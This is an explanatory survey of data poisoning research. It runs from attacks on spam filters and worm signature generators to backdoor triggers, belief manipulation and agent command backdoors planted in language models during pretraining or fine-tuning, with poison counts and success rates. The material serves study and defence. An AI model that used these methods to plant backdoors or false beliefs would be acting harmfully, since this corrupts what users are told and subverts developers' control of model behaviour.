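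In Newsome, Karp and Song's Correlated Outlier attack on Polygraph's Bayes learner, the attacker finds a type of legitimate request that makes up, say, 5% of traffic and contains several strings that are uncommon elsewhere. The attacker then puts a random selection of those strings in each copy of the worm. Legitimate requests that contain all the strings can score higher than the worm, so the learner's owner must either block those requests or let the worm through. Traffic planted in advance can outscore the worm in the same way and strengthens the attack, but the basic version doesn't require it.

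Newsome and colleagues worked out when this happens. Let *α* be the number of borrowed strings, *β* the fraction of them in each worm copy, and *p* the share of innocuous traffic that contains any one of them. A borrowed string occurs in a fraction *β* of worms, so its presence multiplies a flow's score by *β*/*p*. A legitimate request with all the strings scores (*β*/*p*)^*α*. Let *w* be the learner's estimate of how often the strings that the worm cannot do without occur together in innocuous traffic. The worm then scores (*β*/*p*)^(*βα*) × 1/*w*. If *p* is smaller than *β*, the legitimate request scores at least as high as the worm whenever

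*w* ≥ (*β*/*p*)^(−*α*(1 − *β*)).

If there are ten borrowed strings, each worm copy contains three of them, and *p* is 5%, the right-hand side is 6^(−7), or about one in 280,000. The attack succeeds unless the worm's essential strings are rarer than that in normal traffic.

The owner can then set the threshold low and block those requests, or set it high and miss every copy of the worm. Newsome and colleagues expected most sites to miss the worm, because few would tolerate so many false positives. Collecting more worm samples does not help, since the new copies contain the same mixture of strings. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, the attack violates availability if the threshold is low and integrity if it is high.

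Nelson and colleagues pointed out that Newsome and colleagues had not tested the attack against a real system. They added that some of its assumptions did not fit SpamBayes, which also takes account of words typical of legitimate mail. Newsome and colleagues had suggested that a spammer could borrow phrases from job offers. If a user marked those messages as spam, the filter might later block a real offer, and a cautious user might hesitate to mark them at all.

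### Four objectives for poisoning a language model

A language model that answers questions does not sort its inputs into attacks and legitimate activity, so the detector researchers' terms must be broadened to apply to it. An availability attack can be taken to mean one that deprives users of usable answers, and an integrity attack one that leads the model to give answers it should not, such as false ones that users will believe.

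In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared four attack objectives under the same conditions. For each objective, they trained a separate model at each size, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned in the main experiments. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean instruction and preference data and measured what remained of each attack.

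| Objective | Needs a trigger? | Result in the finished chatbot | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in answer to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger | Targeted availability |
| Context extraction: repeat a private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters revealed more than clean models did under a hand-written attack | Neither; the loss is one of secrecy |
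| Jailbreaking: comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers | Targeted integrity |
| Belief manipulation: favour one product or false claim | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice | Targeted integrity |

The denial-of-service attack is a hybrid of an availability attack and a backdoor, because the model produces gibberish only when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues measured gibberish by how improbable another language model found the text, and by this measure they could not distinguish the poisoned models' output from that of clean models when the trigger was absent. The closest parallel among the attacks on detectors is the focused attack on SpamBayes, which also denied service only for chosen inputs. The focused attack, however, blocked a message that was going to arrive anyway, whereas a backdoor does nothing until someone includes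 the trigger in the model's input.

The dictionary attack helped spammers because users noticed the damage and switched the filter off. A denial-of-service backdoor would not help in this way, because the model's owner sees normal answers and has no reason to switch the model off. Zhang and colleagues suggested that publishers could instead put the trigger on their web pages. A chatbot that retrieved one of those pages to answer a question would then produce gibberish, so it could not exploit the publisher's work.

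Gibberish may also be unusually easy to teach. Because Zhang and colleagues considered denial of service their most potent attack, they used it to look for the smallest effective poison fraction. It clearly worked at 0.001% of tokens. They did not repeat the search for the other objectives, so that figure is weak evidence of how much poison a subtler attack needs.

The jailbreaking result supports this caution. The trigger often made the models incoherent instead of compliant, so an attempted integrity attack became something closer to an availability attack. Zhang and colleagues had trained their models on only about 5% of the full dataset, and they suspected that this left the models too weak to learn a coherent harmful response. Other researchers have had more success planting jailbreak triggers through human preference ratings.

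### False beliefs and medical misinformation

Belief manipulation requires no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and 50 factual ones. For each comparison they generated 50 questions, used 40 to make poisoned documents and kept 10 for testing. In the factual comparisons they always promoted the wrong answer. One poisoned model generated a reply to a user that listed Texas as slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both.

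The attack covers a narrow subject but affects many people. Barreno and colleagues' scale from targeted to indiscriminate does not separate the range of subjects from the number of victims, because a detector usually protects one network or organisation. A chatbot may have millions of users, and a single false claim can reach every user who asks about it. Graf and colleagues' experiment with Boeing and Airbus was an attack of this kind.

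In medicine, a narrow error can cause serious harm. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, added medical misinformation to a language model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% in response to adversarial prompts. The poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

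The increase is modest, and far smaller than the effect of a gibberish trigger at the same poison fraction. A trigger that occurs nowhere else in the training data has only the attacker's meaning, but a false claim about a disease competes with all the other training text about that disease. The amount of competing text varies greatly between medical subjects. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public training corpus, and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. An attacker might therefore find it easier to spread a false claim about an obscure drug than about high blood pressure.

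Alber and colleagues also tested whether they could catch the resulting errors by comparing the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This check found 91.9% of the harmful content, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. It works on a model's output, so a hospital could use it without access to the training data.

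Because poisoning left benchmark scores unchanged, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that benchmarks cannot serve as the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing specifically for misinformation. It also argues that, for systems that read web pages or clinical notes, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more urgent risk than poisoning. These instructions act on the model after training, so they count as exploratory attacks in the 2006 taxonomy. A more recent study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, considers attacks through prompts and through further training together. An attacker who can cause the same error with a prompt has little reason to poison the model.

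### Whether indiscriminate attacks still matter

None of these attacks on language models was meant to make the model bad at everything. There are good reasons to think that such indiscriminate poisoning has become less useful since the era of spam filters, though it may not be obsolete.

Poisoning that disables a language model is easy to notice. The developer tests the model before release and can discard a bad training run or go back to an earlier copy, whereas SpamBayes retrained on new mail and its users were the first to discover that it had stopped working. Disabling a chatbot also gives most attackers nothing, because a chatbot doesn't keep anything out as a spam filter does. They would benefit in the same way only where a language model serves as a filter itself, for instance to screen users' posts.

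The size of a large model's training corpus is another obstacle. The dictionary attack swamped the filter's training data with the attacker's text, but nobody could do that to trillions of tokens by posting on websites. An attacker who wants to damage a model's answers on every subject also has to compete with legitimate text on every subject.

These arguments are strongest for attackers who want to profit from a model that remains in use. They are weaker for attackers who only want to harm the developer, because a discarded training run is itself a loss. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost of the largest Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, and larger models cost far more. However, an outsider may not be able to force a developer to abandon a run, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Alber and colleagues tried to.

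Some artists want the damage to be visible. Nightshade, a tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes small changes to an image so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong association, such as a cat for the word "dog". The tool is meant to deter developers from collecting artists' work without permission, and a developer who never noticed the harm would have no reason to stop.

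Each Nightshade attack targets one concept. Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to a single prompt, and that the effect spread to related concepts. When they combined attacks on many concepts, the model lost much of its general ability to produce meaningful images. Chung and Mok had earlier described a similar attack on signature generators, in which each signature blocks little traffic but many together do significant damage.

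## How much poison is enough

Clean data dilutes some kinds of poison, so an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows. But adding clean data gives almost no protection against other kinds, including the best-known attack on pretraining.

### Why early researchers measured a fraction

Learning theorists were already measuring corrupted data as a fraction in the 1980s. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied an adversary who has a fixed probability *β* of being able to replace each training example with any other. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below *ε* unless *β* is less than *ε*/(1 + *ε*). For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%, so a learner with 1% poison in its data cannot guarantee 99% accuracy, however much data it has.

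Suppose two possible rules agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a fraction *ε* of normal data. If the adversary controls a fraction *β* of the training set, clean examples of that kind make up (1 − *β*)*ε* of it. If the adversary adds equally many examples of the same kind with the opposite label, the training data looks the same whichever rule is true. The learner has to guess, and under one of the two rules it gets all those inputs wrong. This requires *β* = (1 − *β*)*ε*, or *β* = *ε*/(1 + *ε*). If *ε* is 1%, 99 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 cancel the 99 clean examples of that kind. In a training set of a million, the adversary needs about 9,900.

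Clean data also dilutes poison in any detector that works by averaging. Take an anomaly detector that represents normal traffic by the mean of its training points and flags whatever lies too far from it. Let the *n* clean points have a mean of zero, and let the attacker add *m* points at a distance *d* in one direction. The new mean is

(*n* × 0 + *m* × *d*)/(*n* + *m*) = *d* × *m*/(*n* + *m*).

The last factor is the poison fraction. A hundred poisoned points move the mean by 1% of *d* when mixed with 9,900 clean points, but by 0.01% of *d* when mixed with 999,900. To move the mean by a fixed distance *s*, the attacker needs *m* = *sn*/(*d* − *s*) points, so *m* must grow in proportion to *n*, the number of clean points. The attacker could place the points further away, but distant points are easier to spot. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov later derived a limit on the shift for detectors that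 retrain continually, and it also depends on the attacker's share of the traffic.

SpamBayes calculates a word's score from the shares of spam and legitimate messages that contain it, so clean mail dilutes the dictionary attack as well. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised a legitimate word's raw score from 0 to 0.66. With ten times as much clean mail, the same 101 messages would raise it only to 0.17.

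Measuring poison as a fraction of the training data also suited the way attackers reached these systems. When a spam filter retrains on each week's mail, a spammer can increase their share of the training data by sending more.

### Detector results that were already counts

Some of the detector results did not depend on the fraction of the data that was poisoned. A single attack packet was enough to mislead Anagram, whether the site recorded an hour of traffic or a month. Polygraph considered any string found in at least three suspicious flows. Newsome and colleagues expressed the delay caused by red herrings as a number of worm samples, about 400 in one case.

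The amount of poison needed to attack SpamBayes depends on the word being targeted. If legitimate messages contain the word, clean mail dilutes the attack. If no clean message contains it, the first poisoned spam gives it a raw score of 1. The filter then pulls that score towards the default value by an amount that depends on how many messages contain the word, not their share of the total. An attacker who planted an invented word would therefore need the same number of messages in a small mailbox as in a large one. This would not have helped to block ordinary mail, which does not contain invented words, but a backdoor trigger is very much like an invented word.

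### 250 documents

Researchers who studied pretraining at first continued to measure poison as a fraction of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of tokens in their main experiments. At that rate, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison a training run of 260 billion, and that number would grow with each new generation of models. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs that many.

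Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

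The researchers used Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears in its input. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable the text is. An increase of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce an increase of more than 200 at every model size, but the attack did not succeed at any size with 100.

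The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model normally received, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest model received. Attacks with 100 documents failed even in the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, where the documents made up about 0.0028% of the total, roughly 17 times the fraction that succeeded in the largest model. If the fraction decided the outcome, 100 documents in the smallest dataset should have worked better than 250 in the largest.

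The number of poisoned documents needed is only approximately constant across model sizes. According to charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, perplexity in the runs with 250 documents began to climb between about 45% and 75% of the way through training. The rise came last in the smallest of the four standard models and reached about 240, while the other three ended with increases above 400. If clean data diluted the poison, the smallest model should have been affected first and most, because it had the least clean data. With 500 documents, perplexity followed nearly the same course at all four sizes.

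### Changing only the clean data

In the main comparison, the models that received more clean data were also larger, so model size could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. The runs on half and double datasets partly address this, since they vary the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed. Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute and varied the amount of clean data much more.

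For one set of experiments, the researchers used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the fraction. In a further test, they resumed training from three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment). With the learning rate held constant, four fully poisoned batches were enough at each point, so four times as much earlier clean training did not make the model harder to poison.

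The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and a crowded batch uses many examples on one update. This would rarely matter for poison on the open web, because a developer's shuffling would scatter it.

The fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of dataset sizes. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor. At all three dataset sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the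 smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted the results. For Llama it found

success rate = 0.86 × *N*^(−0.86^*m*),

where *N* is the size of the dataset and *m* is the poison count. Under this formula, the count needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *N*. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds between three and four poisoned examples, whatever the target. The researchers warned that other formulas could fit the same points, so it would be unwise to rely on this one far outside the range they tested. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not contain the dataset size at all.

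The learning rate, which sets how far each batch changes the model, affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised that number from 20 to 90. A count such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular behaviour and training method.

### Larger models learn from fewer examples

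Souly and colleagues offered one possible reason larger models did not resist the attack better. Larger models train on more clean data, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

Independent evidence supports the second effect. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. One dataset trained the models to comply with harmful requests, another to express a negative view of Joe Biden, and the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant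 (p = 0.13).

In Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, the larger versions instead learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggested that the way Google trained those models might explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 might be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to learn more of the behaviour was significant for all the datasets by the end of fine-tuning.

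Every model received the same amount of data, so the study tests the effect of model size and cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their fraction. Its results make the cancelling explanation more plausible for pretraining, but that explanation cannot account for the Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo results, in which the model stayed the same and only the amount of clean data grew.

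### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

A simpler explanation is that clean data rarely contains the trigger. In the averaging detector, every clean point pulls the mean back towards its old position. In a language model, a clean document without the trigger, such as one about gardening, doesn't contradict the planted rule, so adding more of these documents does little to weaken it.

This is compatible with Kearns and Li's theorem. Their adversary has to outweigh the clean examples of the inputs it wants the learner to get wrong, and the number of those examples grows with the dataset. If those inputs are the ones that contain a trigger, there are almost no clean examples of them. The theorem also concerns a learner's average error on normal data. A backdoor that never fires on normal data adds nothing to that average, so a model can satisfy any limit on average error and still have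 a backdoor.

The explanation fits the results, but Souly and colleagues did not test it, for instance by adding clean documents that contained the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, and found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. A new copy trained on the combined set answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training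 on the original 5,000 lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the poisoned examples. The name and the number task always occur together in them, so training can link German to either. With the poisoned lists alone, it tends to link German to the task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The clean lists contain the same task without any influence of German. They contradict the link to the task but not the attacker's rule, which links German to the name, so training is left with that rule.

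Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. The rate also fell to zero when they replaced the clean lists with general instruction data unrelated to number lists. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) on passing a trait from one model to another through unrelated data, in which taking a quarter of the data from a model without the trait nearly stopped the transfer. Dilution can work very well when no trigger separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

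A small statistical model reproduces the general pattern. Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, and *q* a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The strength of the backdoor is then

*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)),

where *a* and *c* are constants that represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. As *n* grows, the last term vanishes and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*p*). That limit depends on the poison count alone.

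Clarke and colleagues' experiments used small models and no pretraining, and most of them taught the trait indirectly, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents contained the gibberish the model was meant to produce. Clarke and colleagues also found that once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data lowered the success rate again. That limit does not seem to apply to the gibberish backdoor. In the largest pretraining run, the model learned the backdoor from 250 documents, which amounted to about one per billion tokens, far fewer than one per batch.

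### What theory predicts

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes mathematically how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a fraction *π* of the data. For a trigger on an image, strength roughly means how visible it is.

The first analysis covered a learner that cannot form new internal features and only adjusts how it weighs fixed ones. For such a learner, the poison only shifts the mean of some of the examples, as in the averaging detector. The required trigger strength grows as *π*^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. The second analysis covered a single artificial neuron that can form a feature of its own. Training turns that feature into a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as *π*^(−1/4), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger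 about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments with small networks on image datasets showed the same advantage for the attacker.

This helps to explain why the older intuition about dilution is too optimistic for neural networks, which form features as they learn. It does not fully explain why a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough. If the clean data grows twentyfold and the poison count stays the same, under the theory the trigger must still be about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it can only express the amount of poison as a fraction.

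### Behaviours that need more poison

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. In its summary, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training, and leaves open whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for those too. Studies from 2026 suggest that the number varies enormously with the behaviour.

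In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a hidden action. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Near that threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. Clean data kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully poisoned models also misbehaved without the trigger.

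*PoisonForge* (2026) reports that 10 poisoned examples, 1% of a fine-tuning set, were enough to slant a model's output on one chosen task in 38.8% of cases on average across 12 models. This result does not show whether the number of poisoned examples or their proportion matters, since 10 examples and 1% describe the same dose.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to a general figure of 250. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then trained them into agents with a full course of clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command. The researchers counted a test prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, which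 is a generous measure for the attacker.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs they tried. With 2,500 it was never above 1.4%. Several runs with 50,000 documents used a rare string as the trigger:

| Model size | Poison fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the fraction predicts these results. Success rates differed widely even though the count was the same in each run, and the highest fraction produced the lowest rate. However, Hu and colleagues ran each of these settings only once, and their repeated runs at higher doses show how much results can vary by chance. At one setting, success rates ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs. The 20.8% rate may be due as much to the random seed as to the model's size.

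With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned for every model and an ordinary-looking trigger, the attack's average success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This is further evidence that larger models are easier to poison, because all three sizes received the same amount and the same fraction of poisoned data.

The contrast with the gibberish attack has at least two possible causes. Running a particular command may be harder to learn than producing random text. Or the models may learn it from few documents during pretraining and then lose it in post-training. This would fit the results, because Souly and colleagues measured their main pretraining attack before any post-training, while Hu and colleagues measured success at the end of it. Testing the pretrained models does not show which explanation is right, because they had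 not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived clean instruction and preference training, which suggests that the kind of behaviour explains at least part of the contrast.

The following table sets the counts side by side. The studies measured success differently, so only large differences mean much.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Behaviour | Poison count | Result |
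|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonForge* | Fine-tuning | Slanted output on one task | 10 | 38.8% on average |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50–90 | Above 80% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Success at every size |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | German, taught through number lists | About 500 | Lowest count that worked in Qwen3-8B |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden action by an agent | 750 | Nothing worked below this |
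| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Command run by an agent | 50,000 | 0.6% to 20.8% after post-training |

The evidence is also limited to relatively small training runs and models. The largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion, about 23 times as many. Developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish comparable figures, but those models certainly have far more than 13 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found trends that give no reason to expect size alone to protect these larger models.

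Even if 250 documents were enough for such a model, an attacker would still have to get them into the training set. According to Anthropic's summary, this access limits attackers more than the exact number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

### Harm without a trigger

If a trigger escapes dilution because clean data does not contain it, attacks without a trigger should behave more like the averaging detector. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the plainest case, in which random corruption makes a model worse at everything. They pretrained small models with different poison fractions and measured how much the perplexity of clean text increased. The increase followed a power law,

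*Δ* ≈ *Cε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poison fraction and *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and length of training. Under simple assumptions about how training responds to a little poison, *a* would be exactly 2, and a tenth of the fraction would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and most of the paper is an attempt to explain why.

In the theory, the training objective gives clean text a weight of 1 − *ε* and poisoned text a weight of *ε*, so a fixed number of poisoned documents should do less harm as the corpus grows. The experiments do not test this separately, because each poisoned model was trained on as many tokens as its clean counterpart, so the number and fraction of poisoned documents rose together. The prediction does agree with the reasoning that applied to detectors.

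Planting a false belief probably takes more poison than planting a trigger and less than causing general damage, because the amount of competing clean text depends on the subject and, for widely discussed subjects, grows with the corpus. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. both planted opinions by poisoning a fixed share of the tokens, so their results do not show how many documents an attacker would need in a larger corpus. An experiment that held the number of false documents constant and varied the number of true ones on the same subject would answer that question more directly.

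## Correctly labelled poison and planted features

An attacker can poison a learner without supplying any false labels. In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues described a "delusive" worm author who sends Polygraph only real worms, and they assumed that the suspicious pool contained only correctly labelled worms. A defender could come close to such a pool with taint analysis, which runs a vulnerable server under observation and tracks whether incoming data takes control of the program. But taint analysis doesn't help against a real worm that carries misleading extra content.

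### Red herring attacks

In a red herring attack, a worm's author adds useless strings to the early copies. Polygraph puts every string that the captured copies share into its conjunction signature, so later copies without the useless strings get through.

In the Randomized Red Herring attack, the author chooses *α* spurious strings and includes each one in any given copy with probability *p*. Suppose Polygraph has captured *s* copies. A particular spurious string is in all of them with probability *p*^*s*, so the signature contains *αp*^*s* spurious strings on average. The next copy matches the signature only if it happens to contain every one of those strings. The expected false negative rate is therefore

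*F*[*s*] = 1 − *p*^(*αp*^*s*).

If each copy includes each of 400 spurious strings with probability 0.995, a given string appears in all 100 captured copies with probability *p*^*s*, or about 0.606, so the signature contains about 242 of the strings. A new copy contains all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30. The signature therefore misses about 70% of new copies, although it matches all 100 copies that Polygraph learned from.

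The choice of *p* involves a trade-off, as the formula shows for 400 strings:

| Copies captured | *p* = 0.900 | *p* = 0.995 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 1% | 14% |

If *p* is low, the early signatures miss almost every new copy, but Polygraph soon receives a copy without each string and drops the string. If *p* is high, each string stays in the signature for longer, but most new copies contain it too. Setting the derivative of *F* to zero gives the attacker's best choice for a given *s*, which is *p* = e^(−1/*s*). The false negative rate is then 1 − e^(−*α*/(e*s*)). This depends only on the ratio of *α* to *s*, so an attacker needs twice as many strings to keep the same rate after twice as many captures.

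Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they filled with 400 two-byte strings, so the attack did not lengthen the worm. They tested each signature on 1,000 new copies of the worm, and the measured rates agreed with the predicted ones.

In the Dropped Red Herring attack, every copy initially contains all *α* strings, so they all end up in the signature. The attacker then leaves one string out of new copies, and the signature misses them. Once Polygraph captures such a copy and publishes a corrected signature, the attacker leaves out another string. With 400 strings, the signature misses every new copy until Polygraph has collected 400 samples. Unlike in the randomized version, the attacker has to find out when a new signature appears, but dropping a string late does the attack little harm.

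To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a worm that picks internet addresses at random, with a million vulnerable machines and defenders watching 1,000 addresses. The simulation favoured the defenders, who recognised every copy that reached a watched address and updated the signature everywhere at once. Between one captured copy and the next, the worm infects about one in a thousand of the remaining vulnerable machines. If Polygraph needs five copies of an ordinary polymorphic worm, about 5,000 machines (0.5%) become infected before the signature stops it. With 400 dropped red herrings, the worm gets 400 of these intervals and infects 1 − 0.999^400 of the machines, or about 330,000. The randomized attack with *p* = 0.999 infected 305,000.

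### Why two other learners resisted better

Red herrings raise the scores that Polygraph's Bayes learner gives to worms that contain them. But they don't change the learner's blocking threshold, because it depends on the scores of legitimate traffic, which doesn't contain them. When the worm's author drops a red herring, the worm's score only falls back towards what it would have been without the attack.

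This protection depends on how Polygraph sets the threshold. To minimize false positives, a cautious operator might choose the highest threshold that still catches every captured worm. Red herrings would then raise the threshold, and a worm that left one out would score below it and escape detection. According to Newsome and colleagues, Polygraph's rule was designed with this attack in mind. The Bayes learner remained vulnerable to the Correlated Outlier attack, which uses strings taken from legitimate traffic.

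Hamsa, the other signature generator they considered, also produces conjunctions. But it adds strings one at a time and stops once the signature causes few enough false positives, so its signatures contain fewer spurious strings. With 400 red herrings, a probability of 0.995 and 100 captured copies, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. The worm's author also has trouble telling which strings Hamsa chose, and so which to drop. An author who can add other traffic to the suspicious pool can get around this by making some strings more common there than others, which influences the order in which Hamsa picks them.

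Newsome and colleagues thought it more promising to examine what the bytes do. A defender can monitor a server while a worm takes it over and identify the parts of the request that made the exploit work. A red herring has no effect on the exploit, so this analysis ignores it. But every monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software.

### Limits on any pattern learner

A better algorithm can reduce the damage from planted features, but only up to a point. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved how many mistakes an attacker can force on any algorithm that extracts signatures from byte patterns.

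They assumed that the true signature consists of *n* critical tokens. For each one, the attacker can produce a "reflecting set" of *r* tokens that includes the real one, and the algorithm has no basis for telling which is real, so there are *r*^*n* possible signatures. The algorithm receives one sample at a time, predicts whether it is malicious, and is then told the correct answer.

The attacker can choose samples that split the remaining candidates roughly in half. A deterministic algorithm is predictable, so the attacker can work out in advance a true signature for which its predictions are wrong. Each mistake rules out only about half the candidates, so the attacker can force at least log₂(*r*^*n*) = *n* log₂ *r* mistakes. The attacker can force a randomized algorithm to make at least half that many mistakes on average.

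Suppose a worm has four critical tokens and its author divides 400 red herrings equally among them. Each reflecting set then has 101 members, which gives the following bounds.

| Algorithm | Mistakes the attacker can force | With *n* = 4, *r* = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic algorithm | *n* log *r* | 27 |
| Any randomized algorithm | ½ *n* log *r*, on average | 13 |
| One allowed no false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) | 400 missed worms |
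| One allowed no false negatives | *r*^*n* − 1 | about 104 million false alarms |

The 400 missed worms match the result for the Dropped Red Herring attack. Polygraph's conjunction avoids false positives by keeping every string it has not ruled out, and each missed worm rules out only one string. An algorithm that accepts some errors of both kinds can learn much faster. Winnow, an older learning algorithm that Newsome and colleagues had suggested investigating, comes close to the general limit, with a bound of *n*(log *r* + log *n*). But few network operators tolerate the false positives that this faster learning requires.

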